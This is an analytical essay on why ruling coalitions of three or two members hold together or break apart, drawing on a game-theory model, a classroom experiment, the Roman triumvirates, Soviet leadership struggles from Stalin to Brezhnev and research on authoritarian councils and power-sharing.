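Economists had 132 students at the University of Hawaii play a version of this game for money, and many accepted the short-sighted offer. The three players in each game had powers of 20, 35 and 45 and bargained over a pot that was usually $5. If all three had looked ahead, they would all have stayed in every time. In the early games, that happened about 30% of the time, and at least half of the games ended with one player taking everything. With more practice, the share of games in which all three stayed in rose to about 40%.

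The players with power 35 offered to form a pair with the weakest player in 73% of their opening proposals. This was a sensible choice against opponents who might not look ahead, and it earned them $2.84 on average, compared with the $1.75 they would have received if all three had stayed and shared the pot. When the weakest player proposed the same pair and the offer passed, the player with power 35 then expelled him 79% of the time. So Tullock's purges can start even if only one member of a group can't see the danger, because his far-sighted colleagues then have a reason to use him.

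In sessions where the last game was worth $50, all three players stayed in 62% of the time, compared with 40% in sessions where it was worth less. With only 11 sessions, this difference could be due to chance, though the larger pot did have an effect in a statistical model of the individual games. Rulers have far more to lose than $50, which should make them think harder. But the students improved because they could play up to 15 times, and a ruler who misjudges his first purge may not survive to learn from it.

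### If rulers are unsure who would win

The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's relative power. Ruler 3 refuses to help 4 expel 5 because he knows he is weaker than 4. If he wrongly believed himself stronger, both would agree to expel 5, each expecting to dispose of the other afterwards. Rulers who have never fought each other could easily make this mistake, particularly if their power rests on new weapons or on troops whose loyalty nobody has tested.

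The model also assumes that the side with more power always wins and loses almost nothing in the fight. Suppose instead that each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the combined power. If two rulers have powers 4 and 5, the stronger one already gets 5/9 of the resources. Fighting would give him a 5/9 chance of getting everything, which is worth the same on average. Any damage from the fighting would therefore leave him worse off on average, so the pair holds together.

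The same change removes the advantage of having three rulers. If rulers 3 and 4 attack ruler 5, they win with probability 7/12, and ruler 3 then gets 3/7 of the resources. His expected share is therefore 3/12, the same as he started with. When fights are this uncertain, nobody gains from a purge, and two rulers are as safe as three. Three are safer than two only if a small advantage in strength reliably decides a fight.

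Acemoglu and colleagues name two further limits of their model. The rulers play the game only once, with no later shocks to anyone's power, and anyone the group expels has no say in what happens next. Real exiles can raise armies and come back, and a ruler who expects to need someone later may prefer to keep that person as an ally.

### Pompey, Crassus and Caesar

Rome twice had an alliance of three powerful men that lost one member and ended in war between the other two. Pompey, Crassus and Caesar formed the first, now called the first triumvirate, some time between July 60 BC and January 59 BC, because each wanted things from the Roman state that he could not get alone. It was a private pact, and they never held an office by that name.

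Pompey, the most celebrated general of the day, wanted land for his veterans and approval for the settlement he had imposed on the eastern provinces. Crassus was one of the richest men in Rome and the patron of businessmen who had bid too much for the right to collect taxes in Asia. He was Pompey's rival and had helped defeat Pompey's proposals in 60 BC. Caesar had the least power of the three, but he was on good terms with both and had won election as consul, the highest annual office, for 59 BC. As consul, he could push through the laws his partners wanted.

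Caesar's reward was a command in Gaul, where he built up an army. The three renewed their pact in 56 BC. The following year Pompey and Crassus served as consuls together and secured five-year commands, Pompey in Spain and Crassus in Syria, and Caesar got five more years in Gaul. Each now had provinces and legions, so each could have resisted if the other two had tried to push him aside.

Crassus used his command to invade the Parthian empire, east of Syria. In June 53 BC the Parthians destroyed his army at Carrhae and killed him. Civil war between Caesar and Pompey began in January 49 BC.

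Crassus's death is a useful test because a foreign enemy killed him, not his partners, and we can look at what the other two did next. A rough count of legions also fits the model. When the civil war began in 49 BC, Caesar had ten legions and Pompey's side had fifteen. Crassus had taken seven into Parthia. If he had still had them, he and Caesar would together have had seventeen, and no one man would have outweighed the other two. These figures come from different years, though, and Pompey's fifteen legions fought for his allies in the Senate as well as for him.

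The same legion count also reveals a weakness in the model. Under the model, Pompey should have expelled Caesar because he had fifteen legions to Caesar's ten, but Caesar won the war. Either legions are a poor measure of power, or the stronger side doesn't always win. If we inferred that Caesar was more powerful from the fact that he won, no result could count against the model.

The timing does not fit well either. In the model, two rulers split as soon as they are left alone, but Caesar and Pompey lasted about three and a half years. In 52 BC Pompey supported a law that allowed Caesar to stand for consul without coming to Rome, and in 51 BC he opposed an attempt to strip Caesar of his command immediately.

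The final crisis looks more like what the theory describes, because whoever gave up his army first would have had to rely on the other's word. In 50 BC a tribune named Curio, an ally of Caesar, proposed that Caesar and Pompey both give up their commands. The Senate approved by a huge majority, but Pompey refused. By the time Pompey offered to accept, Caesar no longer trusted him to follow if Caesar disarmed first. Caesar had grown more suspicious because two of his legions had gone to Italy for a war against Parthia that never took place.

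### Whether Crassus's death caused the war

Ancient and modern writers have often treated the break between Caesar and Pompey as inevitable. The nineteenth-century historian Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, put Crassus's death and the rupture between the "joint rulers" in the title of a single chapter. He thought that monarchy had already defeated the republic years before the war, and that Pompey and Caesar were fighting over which of them would be monarch. His account fits the model, since it leaves two men competing for a position only one of them could hold.

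Erich Gruen's *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* gives a very different picture. According to the blog Obstinate Classicist, in *568. The Last Generation of the Roman Republic by Erich S. Gruen* (2013), Gruen refuses to read these decades in the light of the civil war that followed. He denies that the Republic was collapsing. In the summary on another blog, All Things Andy Gavin, the conservatives in the Senate and an ambitious tribune worked so hard to separate Pompey from Caesar that each man could save his dignity only by fighting. Splitting up an alliance was ordinary Roman politics, and nobody involved intended a catastrophe.

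If Gruen is right, Crassus's death did not by itself make war likely. The events of 53 to 50 BC support this view. Pompey and Caesar went on helping each other after Carrhae, and most senators wanted both of them to disarm. A few different decisions in 50 BC might have kept the peace. Historians have also grown cautious about blaming the death of Julia, Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife. The two men did not visibly break with each other when she died in 54 BC, although several ancient writers thought her death had made a clash inevitable.

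A defender of the model could reply that it explains why the alliance became fragile, while Gruen explains why it broke when it did. Had Crassus lived, Pompey would have had to worry about which side Crassus would join. This reply is plausible but weaker than the model's claim, because a fragile partnership between two men might last for decades if nobody sets out to break it.

It is also unclear whom to count as a power. The three allies never controlled Rome completely. Voters rejected their candidates in the elections for 54 and 53 BC, and Cato, their leading opponent, had a conservative following in the Senate throughout. After Crassus died, Pompey moved towards this group. If it counts as a third power, Rome still had three players in 50 BC, and the model might predict that they would stay in balance. Otherwise, the model predicts a split. Whether the theory succeeds depends on this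 choice, but the theory includes no rule for making it.

### Octavian, Antony and Lepidus

Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus formed the second triumvirate in 43 BC, the year after Caesar's assassination, and a law gave them power over the state. In 42 BC Antony and Octavian defeated the assassins' army in Macedonia, which removed the enemy that had given the three a reason to work together.

Each man's position then depended on where he governed. Antony took the eastern provinces, with their wealth and client kings, and later had the support of Cleopatra, the queen of Egypt. Octavian held Italy and most of the West, where he could recruit Roman soldiers. Lepidus was left with the province of Africa. His share was by far the smallest, but it came with an army. In 36 BC he took it to Sicily to help Octavian against a rebel fleet. After their victory, Lepidus claimed the island. His soldiers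 defected to Octavian, who stripped him of his power and sent him into exile.

According to a textbook published by Macmillan, Lepidus's exile left Antony and Octavian to confront one another, much as in the model. Both wanted more territory. In 31 BC Octavian defeated Antony and Cleopatra at the Battle of Actium, off the coast of Greece. He pursued them to Egypt, where they killed themselves, and in 27 BC the Senate gave him the name Augustus.

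This case supports the model less than the sequence from three rulers to two to one suggests. According to the model, a balanced trio should have protected Lepidus. Antony would be the next target once Lepidus was gone, so he had good reason to oppose the expulsion. But Octavian removed Lepidus on his own, and Antony did not stop him.

Lepidus may already have been too weak to matter. If the powers were 0.5, 4 and 5, for example, the strongest man outweighed the other two combined, and the trio was no longer stable. On this reading, the balance had gone before Lepidus fell, so his fall did not start the collapse. But a man who outweighed both colleagues should have been able to expel Antony as well, and Octavian took another five years to do that. The model leaves out distance, and Antony's army was across the Mediterranean, while Lepidus's was camped beside Octavian's.

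Acemoglu and colleagues also treat power as something a ruler simply has, leaving out that it can depend on whether others obey him. Lepidus went from co-ruler to prisoner when his soldiers stopped obeying him. A count of his legions the week before would have made him seem much stronger than he was.

### How much two cases can prove

Rome's two trios lasted about thirteen and a half years in total. One ended when a member expelled another, and the other when a member died in a foreign war. The two pairs that remained lasted about eight and a half years in total, and both ended in civil war. The trios broke down from within once in thirteen and a half years, while the pairs did so about once every four years, which gives some idea of how strong the evidence is.

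This apparently large difference rests on only three breakdowns. If the number of rulers made no difference and a breakdown was equally likely in any of the 22 years, the chance that at least two of the three would fall in the years with two rulers would still be about one in three. The calculation is crude because it treats the breakdowns as independent, even though the second triumvirate's leaders had learned from the fate of the first. Allowing for that would weaken the evidence further. Historians also remember these two alliances partly because they ended in the fall of the Republic. A trio that governed quietly until its members retired would attract less attention.

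A better test would be to count the members of many ruling groups. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin predict that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. But finding that pattern would not be enough to confirm their explanation, because many countries have an army, a navy and an air force. If each service expects a seat, juntas of three will be common whether or not their members can foresee the next purge.

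## How one member captures a shared apparatus: Soviet collective leadership

Unlike Pompey, Caesar and Octavian, who each commanded legions that would fight for them, the men who shared power in the Soviet Union had no private armies. They all depended on the Communist Party to carry out their orders, supply their officials and settle their disputes. Groups of them set out to rule together three times, after Lenin fell ill in 1922, after Stalin died in 1953 and after Khrushchev lost office in 1964. Each time, the man who ran the party's central office came to outrank the rest.

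On paper, authority in the party flowed upwards. Members chose delegates to a congress, the congress elected a Central Committee, and the Central Committee elected the Politburo, the small group that made the main decisions. (Between 1952 and 1966 it was called the Presidium.) But the Central Committee's Secretariat decided who ran the party in each province, and these provincial secretaries could usually decide which delegates their provinces sent to the congress. The historian Robert Daniels called this loop a "circular flow of power", in which a leader promotes officials and they support him in return. Torigian (2022), who cites Daniels's phrase in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, a study of power struggles after Stalin and Mao, doubts that the loop explains who won. The three episodes give some evidence for each view.

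### Stalin and the Secretariat, 1922–29

Joseph Stalin became general secretary in April 1922, a month before Vladimir Lenin, the party's founder, had his first stroke. The job looked clerical. Stalin's staff kept files on party members, arranged thousands of postings a year and prepared papers for the Politburo. Lenin, one of the first to see the danger, dictated a note in December 1922 warning that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully enough. In January 1923, a year before his death, Lenin added that the party should find a way to move Stalin to another job.

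Leon Trotsky, the commissar for war, had built the Red Army and was the most famous leader after Lenin. Grigory Zinoviev, who ran the party in Petrograd (later Leningrad), and Lev Kamenev, who ran it in Moscow, joined Stalin to keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. Trotsky's best chance to stop Stalin came in March 1923, when Lenin asked him to take up the case against Stalin for bullying the Georgian communists. Trotsky could have used Lenin's notes to attack Stalin at the party congress in April, but he accepted a compromise. He thought Stalin was a mediocrity, and an attack would have looked like a bid for Lenin's place while Lenin was still alive.

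Trotsky did not try to use the army either. The Bolsheviks feared that a general would end their revolution as Napoleon had ended the French one, and Trotsky was the obvious suspect. He also told a party congress in 1924 that nobody could be right against the party. Torigian finds the same attitude in later Soviet and Chinese struggles, where the losers almost never left the party to fight it from outside.

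When Trotsky openly criticised the party machine in late 1923, it was already choosing the delegates who would judge him. Many party branches in Moscow sympathised with the critics, but at a national conference in January 1924 only three delegates voted against condemning them. A year later Trotsky gave up his post as war commissar.

Zinoviev and Kamenev had noticed the problem early. On holiday in the Caucasus in 1923, Zinoviev and several other leaders discussed how to bring the Secretariat under control. As a result, Zinoviev, Trotsky and Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, received seats on the Orgburo, the committee that supervised appointments. They could have used the seats to monitor Stalin's appointments, but Zinoviev attended only once or twice and the other two never went, apparently because none of them thought the work worth his time.

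Zinoviev and Kamenev had a second chance to remove Stalin in May 1924, when Lenin's widow gave Lenin's notes to the Central Committee. They argued for keeping him because they still feared Trotsky more. Early the next year, they wanted to punish Trotsky more severely than Stalin did. Stalin later explained his position by saying that if the party cut off one leader today, it would cut off another tomorrow and a third the day after. His argument was sound, and it made him look moderate.

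By 1925 it was too late for Zinoviev and Kamenev to stop Stalin. Nikolai Uglanov, whom they had accepted as Moscow party secretary because they thought he was on their side, had taken the city's organisation over to Stalin. At the congress that December, Kamenev said openly that Stalin could not unite the leadership. The congress backed Stalin's side by 559 votes to 65. Most of the 65 came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev's own organisation had picked the delegation, so the delegates on both sides voted with the men who had chosen them. Within weeks Stalin's allies travelled to Leningrad and replaced Zinoviev's officials. Zinoviev and Kamenev then made peace with Trotsky, but none of the three had an organisation left, and by the end of 1927 the party had expelled them all.

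Bukharin had helped Stalin defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev. He could have sided with them in 1925, when they still controlled Leningrad, but they wanted faster industrialisation and a harder line towards the peasants, while he and Stalin defended private farming and trade. In 1928, with the left beaten, Stalin began seizing grain by force, and Bukharin realised how dangerous he was. That July he went secretly to Kamenev and told him that Stalin would strangle them all, but Kamenev had no votes left to offer him. An account of the meeting leaked, and Stalin used it as proof that Bukharin was forming a faction, which the party had banned in 1921.

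Bukharin still had allies. Alexei Rykov was premier, Mikhail Tomsky led the trade unions, and Uglanov, who had changed sides again, ran the Moscow party organization. Stalin removed Uglanov first, in November 1928, and put his own men into the trade unions. Bukharin hardly fought back in public because he did not want to break the party's unity, so officials who might have supported him heard little from him until he had lost. He left the Politburo in November 1929.

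Of the Politburo's seven full members in 1924, only Stalin remained by the end of 1930. This looks very much like the series of purges that Tullock described. The contested autocracy became an established one once Stalin could no longer be removed, which some historians date to 1929 and others to the mass arrests of 1937.

### Beria and Malenkov, 1953–55

After Stalin's death in March 1953, his colleagues again divided the posts among themselves. Georgy Malenkov became premier, which looked like the top job because Lenin and Stalin had both held it. Lavrenty Beria took the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which included the political police. Nikita Khrushchev, whom hardly anyone expected to beat the others, gave up the Moscow party organisation to concentrate on Central Committee work. He did not become first secretary, the new title for the general secretary, until September.

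Beria also ran an organisation that all the leaders depended on, but in his case the others saw the danger almost at once. His ministry had its own troops, supplied the leaders' guards and could tap their telephones. Its archives recorded what each of them had done under Stalin. Beria tried hard to be liked. He freed the wife of Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, the day after Stalin's funeral, and he cleared the name of another colleague's dead brother. He also proposed popular reforms. Torigian finds that he had few real disagreements about policy with the men who destroyed him. His friendliness did not stop them fearing what he could do to them.

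The same fear ruled out an ordinary vote. Khrushchev later wrote that if they had simply raised the question, Beria could have ordered his guards to arrest them. So the plotters went to the army. They sent the commander of the Moscow garrison, a supporter of Beria, to an exercise outside the city, and hid officers near the room where the Presidium would meet on 26 June. During the meeting Malenkov pressed a hidden button, and the officers came in and arrested Beria. They held him inside the Kremlin until about midnight, when thirty armed officers took over from the guards around the building. Then they drove him to a military prison. Tank divisions had meanwhile moved into the capital.

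Nobody knows exactly how the Presidium voted, because no official transcript of the meeting has turned up. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that there was no formal vote. Malenkov's assistant claimed that two members supported the arrest, three opposed it and three would not commit themselves, until the officers walked in and everyone agreed. His numbers may be unreliable because he had an interest in making Malenkov look brave, but several officers also remembered that some members seemed surprised.

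Under the party's rules, Beria had a right to attend any meeting that decided his case, but his colleagues kept him in a bunker while the Central Committee condemned him. A special court of eight judges then tried him. Only two had any connection with the justice system, and one of the others was the general who had arrested him. Beria was shot in December.

Malenkov's colleagues removed him as premier in early 1955 without using soldiers. He had run meetings politely and complained when *Pravda*, the party newspaper, gave his speech more space than theirs. In a speech in August 1953, he promised more consumer goods and lower taxes on farms, which made him popular with peasants. His colleagues later accused him of seeking "cheap popularity" with that speech. They also held his long friendship with Beria against him, although Khrushchev had been close to Beria too.

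Molotov, the most senior survivor of Lenin's time, helped bring Malenkov down and regretted it afterwards. "Khrushchev tricked me," he said. He had even wanted Khrushchev to become premier as well as first secretary, which would have given one man the two strongest posts. But in July 1955 Khrushchev used a Central Committee meeting to attack Molotov, and the next year he removed him as foreign minister.

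Meanwhile, Khrushchev replaced 45 of the 84 leading party secretaries in the republics and regions between March 1953 and February 1956, a little more than one a month. A colleague who objected to any single appointment would have seemed petty. Khrushchev also gave regional committees more say over budgets and staff, which pleased the secretaries he had not replaced.

### June 1957

By 1957 most of the Presidium wanted to restrain Khrushchev. He had humiliated colleagues and rushed through reforms, and in May he criticised Molotov at a gathering of writers, many of them not party members. His opponents wanted members to take turns chairing the Presidium, and wanted the political police, now called the KGB, to answer to the whole Presidium instead of to him. Both changes would have weakened his control of the shared apparatus.

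In *'She Saved Him'*, Brown (2025) reconstructs what followed almost hour by hour. Khrushchev's opponents called a sudden Presidium meeting for 18 June, when two of his supporters were away. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister and the most celebrated Soviet commander of the Second World War, was at an exercise 65 kilometres from Moscow because the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had released him for the day. Of the voting members present, six opposed Khrushchev and only Anastas Mikoyan supported him.

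Just before the meeting, Mikoyan whispered to Ekaterina Furtseva, a party secretary without a vote in the Presidium, that their colleagues were plotting something. According to the original record of Leonid Brezhnev's account, she answered that they had to get Zhukov. Sources disagree about who telephoned him. Zhukov raced back by car and arrived late, but in time to help put off the decision. When all eleven voting members attended, seven opposed Khrushchev and four supported him. These figures are based on the positions members took, because Khrushchev's side prevented a formal vote.

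Khrushchev's side had to keep the Presidium from deciding until the Central Committee could meet. His opponents had expected the Presidium to pick its own leader and the Central Committee to approve the choice, which the encyclopedia article *Anti-Party Group* describes as the usual practice. Zhukov told the Presidium that the army would not support removing anyone from the leadership, and military aircraft flew Central Committee members to Moscow. About fifteen to twenty of them then demanded to join the meeting. Ivan Serov, the head of the KGB, and Marshal Ivan Konev simply walked in. Maksim Saburov, one of the seven opponents, said that if officers came today, tanks would come tomorrow.

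The Central Committee met from 22 to 29 June. Zhukov read out documents from Stalin's terror and accused Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people. The accused then had to defend their own past. Khrushchev's conduct received much less attention, though he too had taken part in the terror as party leader in Ukraine. According to a former police officer whom Torigian cites, Serov supplied the papers that damaged the others and destroyed those that would have damaged Khrushchev. The Central Committee expelled Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich from the leadership as an "anti-party group".

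Accounts differ on who saved Khrushchev. Mikoyan wrote that he alone had done it, Zhukov remembered Khrushchev thanking him for it, and Brown argues that Furtseva acted first. The official transcript does not settle the matter, because its editors, who included Brezhnev, cut more than three dozen of Zhukov's remarks. Brezhnev also played up his own part. Drawing on archives and memoirs, Abramova concludes in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR* that Zhukov played the key role. The cuts make that more believable, since the transcript probably understates what he did.

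Charles Bohlen, until recently the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the affair proved that collective leadership was real, and saw no sign that anyone had used or threatened force. But the CIA concluded that collective leadership had become "a mere phrase". The CIA was closer to the truth, since Khrushchev had the Central Committee dismiss Zhukov in October and became premier as well as first secretary in 1958.

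### Khrushchev's fall and Brezhnev's slow rise

In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues used his own method against him. He had shown in 1957 that the Central Committee could overrule the Presidium, so they sounded out Central Committee members for months before they moved. The head of the KGB was on their side, and the defence minister went along. They called Khrushchev back to Moscow from a holiday by the Black Sea, criticised him for two days in the Presidium and agreed to remove him. The Central Committee then approved the decision. This time he could not appeal to it against the Presidium, and he retired without a fight.

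Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, calls Khrushchev's ouster a key moment that scholars have neglected. He argues that Khrushchev was still exceptionally powerful, and that his deputies, who had put up with his failures for years, risked moving against him only when they feared he was about to end their careers.

The regional secretaries who had helped Khrushchev in 1957 had reason to accept his removal in 1964. He had appointed a large share of them, but they now felt safer without him. In 1961 he had introduced rules that forced regular turnover in party committees, and in 1962 he had split most regional committees into one for industry and one for farming, which left many secretaries in charge of only half of what they had run before.

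To prevent a repetition, the victors agreed that one man should not again be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev became first secretary, Alexei Kosygin became premier, and within about a year Nikolai Podgorny was head of state. The three men stayed in the leading posts until 1977, when Brezhnev pushed Podgorny out and took his office. The arrangement had lasted nearly thirteen years, compared with a little over four from Stalin's death to June 1957 and less than six from Lenin's death to Bukharin's removal.

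Losing had become less dangerous, since the defeated men of 1957 had gone to minor posts instead of prison, and Khrushchev received a pension. A leader who expects to survive defeat has less reason to strike first. Brezhnev also reversed the changes that officials hated and let them keep their jobs. Khrushchev's congress of 1961 had replaced about half of the Central Committee, whereas Brezhnev's congresses re-elected roughly four-fifths of it. And everyone in the leadership had helped to remove a first secretary, so Brezhnev knew that it could be done. These changes all came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

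Brezhnev still used his position to gain power over his colleagues, though more slowly than Stalin or Khrushchev had. In 1965 Podgorny moved from the Secretariat to the mostly ceremonial post of head of state, where he no longer handled appointments. Alexander Shelepin, an ambitious rival with friends in the KGB, lost his control commission the same year. Brezhnev and his allies later replaced the KGB's chief, and shortly afterward, in 1967, Shelepin was moved to the trade unions. Brezhnev brought in men he had worked with in Ukraine and Moldavia. By the early 1970s he, not Kosygin, negotiated with foreign leaders.

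It is harder to judge whether Brezhnev had become a personal ruler by the end. Kosygin remained premier until 1980, and senior ministers ran their own fields with little interference. Brezhnev's health failed from the mid-1970s, and a few colleagues took many of the important decisions, including the one to invade Afghanistan in 1979. They might have been able to remove him, but they never tried, because a weak leader who left them alone suited them. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's finding that he made no moves towards personal power seems too generous, given how many old associates he promoted, though he dominated his colleagues without doing away with them.

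### Did appointments decide these struggles, or prestige and force?

Torigian tests a view common among political scientists, that leaders win by offering supporters jobs or better policies within a known group of voters. He makes three claims against it:

- Personal prestige, old grudges and compromising material count for more than patronage or policy.
- Choosing which body decides matters more than winning votes inside any one body.
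- The army and the police do not obey automatically, so both sides have to compete for them.

All three follow from weak institutions, by which he means unclear rules that no neutral party enforced. He calls the result a "knife fight with weird rules". His book covers the struggles after Stalin and Mao, so applying its argument to the 1920s extends it beyond the cases it covers.

| Defeated | Who ran party appointments | Who had the most prestige | What the army and police did |
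|---|---|---|---|
| Trotsky, 1923–25 | Stalin | Trotsky | Stayed out |
| Beria, 1953 | Khrushchev, only recently | Molotov | The army arrested Beria |
| Presidium majority, June 1957 | Khrushchev | Molotov, with Zhukov as a rival | Helped Khrushchev |
| Zhukov, October 1957 | Khrushchev | Zhukov | Did not defend Zhukov |
| Khrushchev, 1964 | Khrushchev in name, his deputies from day to day | Nobody clearly | The KGB helped the plotters |

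The 1920s fit the appointments explanation best. Trotsky had fame and, until January 1925, formal command of the army, yet he lost to Stalin, who controlled party appointments. Torigian (2016) argues in *Prestige, manipulation, and coercion*, the thesis from which his book grew, that leaders who have been successful in war are especially able to dominate such regimes. Trotsky and Zhukov are awkward cases for that claim. But prestige and history still mattered in the 1920s. Stalin's side kept reminding the party that Trotsky had quarrelled with Lenin for years before 1917, and that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed the October rising. These attacks gave delegates a respectable reason to vote as their secretaries wished.

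Beria's arrest fits Torigian's account much better. The plotters needed soldiers to arrest him. They did not win by promoting officials or counting votes, and they kept Beria away from the Central Committee because he knew too much about them.

In June 1957 Khrushchev needed both support in the Central Committee and the help of Zhukov and Serov. Mikoyan later wrote that if the Presidium had presented its decision as final, the Central Committee would certainly have approved it. If he was right, Khrushchev's friends in the provinces could not have helped him unless somebody stopped the Presidium from doing that and brought them to Moscow, which required Zhukov and Serov. But flying in the Central Committee's members would not have saved Khrushchev if most of them had opposed him.

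Khrushchev could not count on a majority in the Central Committee. The 45 secretaries he had installed would have made up only about a third of its 133 full members even if all of them had seats. Many other members were ministers in Moscow who stood to lose from his plan to move economic management to the regions. The Cold War International History Project judges that the result was not at all certain before the meeting opened. Deutscher (1957), a historian writing just after the event, thought the Central Committee was divided too and that none of its factions dared to defy the army. Khrushchev probably gained a solid base of support from his appointments, while waverers saw from the behaviour of the army and the KGB which side was going to win.

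Zhukov's fall four months later shows the limit of armed force. He had just saved Khrushchev, and he had more prestige among soldiers than anyone else in the country, but the army did nothing when Khrushchev dismissed him. Torigian's own account helps explain why, since he observes that in communist states the army and police do not overthrow a united civilian leadership. Zhukov could decide the outcome in June because the Presidium had split. By October Khrushchev had removed his opponents, so Zhukov had no split to exploit.

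Prestige is the weakest part of Torigian's explanation, because it is hard to measure before the result is known. According to a Soviet editor, Khrushchev believed that Molotov would have beaten him by 95% to 5% in a popular vote in 1957. Molotov's prestige would have seemed an obvious reason if he had won, but he lost, so we can point to Zhukov's prestige instead. The evidence is better for compromising material and control of the deciding body, since we can see the winners using both in 1953 and 1957.

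Khrushchev's removal in 1964 is a difficulty for the appointments explanation, because his own appointees removed him. An official who owes his job to a leader has a reason to support that leader only as long as the official expects to keep the job. By then, Khrushchev was also no longer handling appointments day to day. He travelled a great deal, and Brezhnev and Podgorny ran the Secretariat. Their job included speaking to regional secretaries, so they could do so without arousing suspicion.

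### Why colleagues notice late

Whoever administers an instrument that all the rulers share gains an advantage over the others, even if he starts with the least power. In the Soviet Union, the person responsible for appointing a party secretary in Sverdlovsk, for example, could choose someone who would be grateful to him. The other leaders could see nearly all of these appointments, but they would have had to follow hundreds of them to understand their combined effect.

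For a while, the administrator's partners benefit too. Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted Stalin's party apparatus to produce votes against Trotsky, Bukharin wanted it to produce votes against Zinoviev, and Molotov was glad of Khrushchev's help against Malenkov. A co-ruler who objects early loses this help against the rival he fears most at the time. By the time the administrator turns on him, his potential allies have usually lost power.

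Beria's colleagues reacted within four months because the danger was easy to picture. A man who controls the guards can have someone arrested tonight, while a man who controls appointments can only win a vote in two years' time. Co-rulers therefore tend to watch the police and the army closely and leave the paperwork to whoever is willing to do it. (The people who maintain a shared AI system could be in a similar position.)

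Colleagues can take this advantage away only if they can still act against the administrator through a body he has not filled with his own appointees. In 1923 the other leaders had that chance because they held seats on the committee that supervised Stalin's appointments. In 1957 a majority of the Presidium moved against Khrushchev but lost because he had already built up support in the Central Committee, which could overrule the Presidium. The plotters of 1964 succeeded partly because they ran the Secretariat themselves and could secure the Central Committee's support before they acted.

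## When rules, vetoes and rotation hold a ruling group together

After the mass arrests of 1936–38, Stalin ruled alone even though the Politburo's formal procedures stayed almost the same. He decided which members came and what they discussed, and they often met late at night with nobody keeping a record. His health later declined, and between 1950 and 1952 he was often away from Moscow. In those years the other leaders met without him about 40 times a year, with a fixed membership, agendas and committees. They built on these habits when they revived collective leadership after his death.

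In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (circulated in 2009, published in 2013), Boix and Svolik use this history to support their claim that councils, parties and legislatures help a dictatorship's ruling group by making it obvious when the leader breaks the bargain, but restrain him only while his allies could still overthrow him. Allies can do so in a contested autocracy but not in an established one.

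### What a council adds to the threat of revolt

In their model, only the ruler sees the accounts, and there is revenue to share in good years but none in bad ones. If the ruler pays his allies nothing, they can't tell whether the year was bad or he kept the money, and they can punish him only by rebelling. They therefore have to consider rebelling in every bad year, even against an honest ruler, and a ruler who may lose office in any bad year has less reason to be honest. A council that reviews spending lets the allies check what he tells them. An honest ruler can then expect to stay in office longer, so he has more to lose by cheating.

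Putting invented numbers into the formulas shows how much difference a council makes. Suppose half of all years are good and the allies should get 30% of a good year's revenue. The ruler's patience is how much he values next year's income relative to income now, so a ruler with a patience of 0.7 treats $100 next year as worth $70 today.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Patience needed to keep the bargain, without a council | Patience needed with a council | What a ruler with patience 0.7 does |
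|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.52 | Keeps the bargain either way |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Keeps it only if there is a council |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | Breaks it either way |

The council changes this ruler's behavior only when the chance of a revolt is moderate, because strong allies can manage without a council and he cheats weak ones openly.

A challenger's odds depend on how much of the ruler's support has to desert. Suppose governing takes 60% of the power in the country. A ruler with 10% of his own needs allies with another 50%. The people he leaves out hold 40%, so a challenger must also win over allies with 20%, which is two-fifths of the allies' power. If the ruler's own share grows to 30%, he needs allies with only 30%, and the 20% a challenger needs is then two-thirds of the allies' power.

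Boix and Svolik tested the theory on dictatorships since 1950, using legislatures because they are the easiest such institution to count. In the 2009 draft, leaders with a legislature lasted 8.5 years on average, and those without one lasted 6.1. Leaders with a legislature also had about one-eighth the risk of a coup, after allowing for income, growth and other differences. Dictators whose countries depended on a single export, and who therefore probably needed fewer allies, were much less likely to set up a legislature. But oil exports made no clear difference, which fits poorly with that explanation. Dictators who already feel safe from their officers may also be more willing to allow a legislature, which would also explain the lower risk of coups.

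Their example of rotation is Mexico, which had more than 50 presidents in the four decades after independence. In 1928 a gunman killed the president-elect, Álvaro Obregón, and no general was strong enough to take his place. Plutarco Calles, the outgoing president, barred the top generals from running and in 1929 brought the regional bosses into one party. About a quarter of the army rebelled and lost. From 1934 the presidency changed hands every six years, without a coup, until the party lost an election in 2000. A Mexican president could choose his cabinet and his successor, but he had to leave on time, so other politicians had little to gain by tying their careers to him permanently.

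Mexico and the Soviet Union may be poor guides to other countries. *Strong leader, fragile party* (Furusawa, 2025) reports that when the political scientist Benjamin Smith removed both from an earlier dataset, the link between ruling parties and long-lived regimes was no longer statistically significant.

### Which leaders accept limits, and what they hand over

Anne Meng, a political scientist who studies African dictatorships, argues that leaders accept real limits when they are weak. A new president who could easily fall to a coup may have to give a rival the vice-presidency or the defence ministry to stay in power, while a strong president can refuse. She also found that many ruling parties that researchers had classed as strong did not survive the founder's death or departure, so they had presumably depended on him more than they restrained him.

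If she is right, a ruling group has to settle its rules before any member becomes more powerful than the others. The comparison between constrained and unconstrained leaders would also be partly a comparison between weak and strong ones.

Furusawa objects that strong leaders build parties too. Eduard Shevardnadze dominated Georgian politics in the 1990s and founded a ruling party, while Boris Yeltsin, a much weaker leader in Russia, did not. In Furusawa's model, a strong leader may create a flimsy party to postpone a fight with his allies that he knows he can't avoid forever. The existence of a party or council is therefore little evidence that it restrains anyone.

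The posts that Meng has in mind give a rival the means to fight, and Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, points out that the rival can also use those means to attack. In 1979 a peace agreement in Chad gave the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry to the three main warring factions, which were then supposed to merge their armies. Before the armies had merged, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and he had defeated it by 1982.

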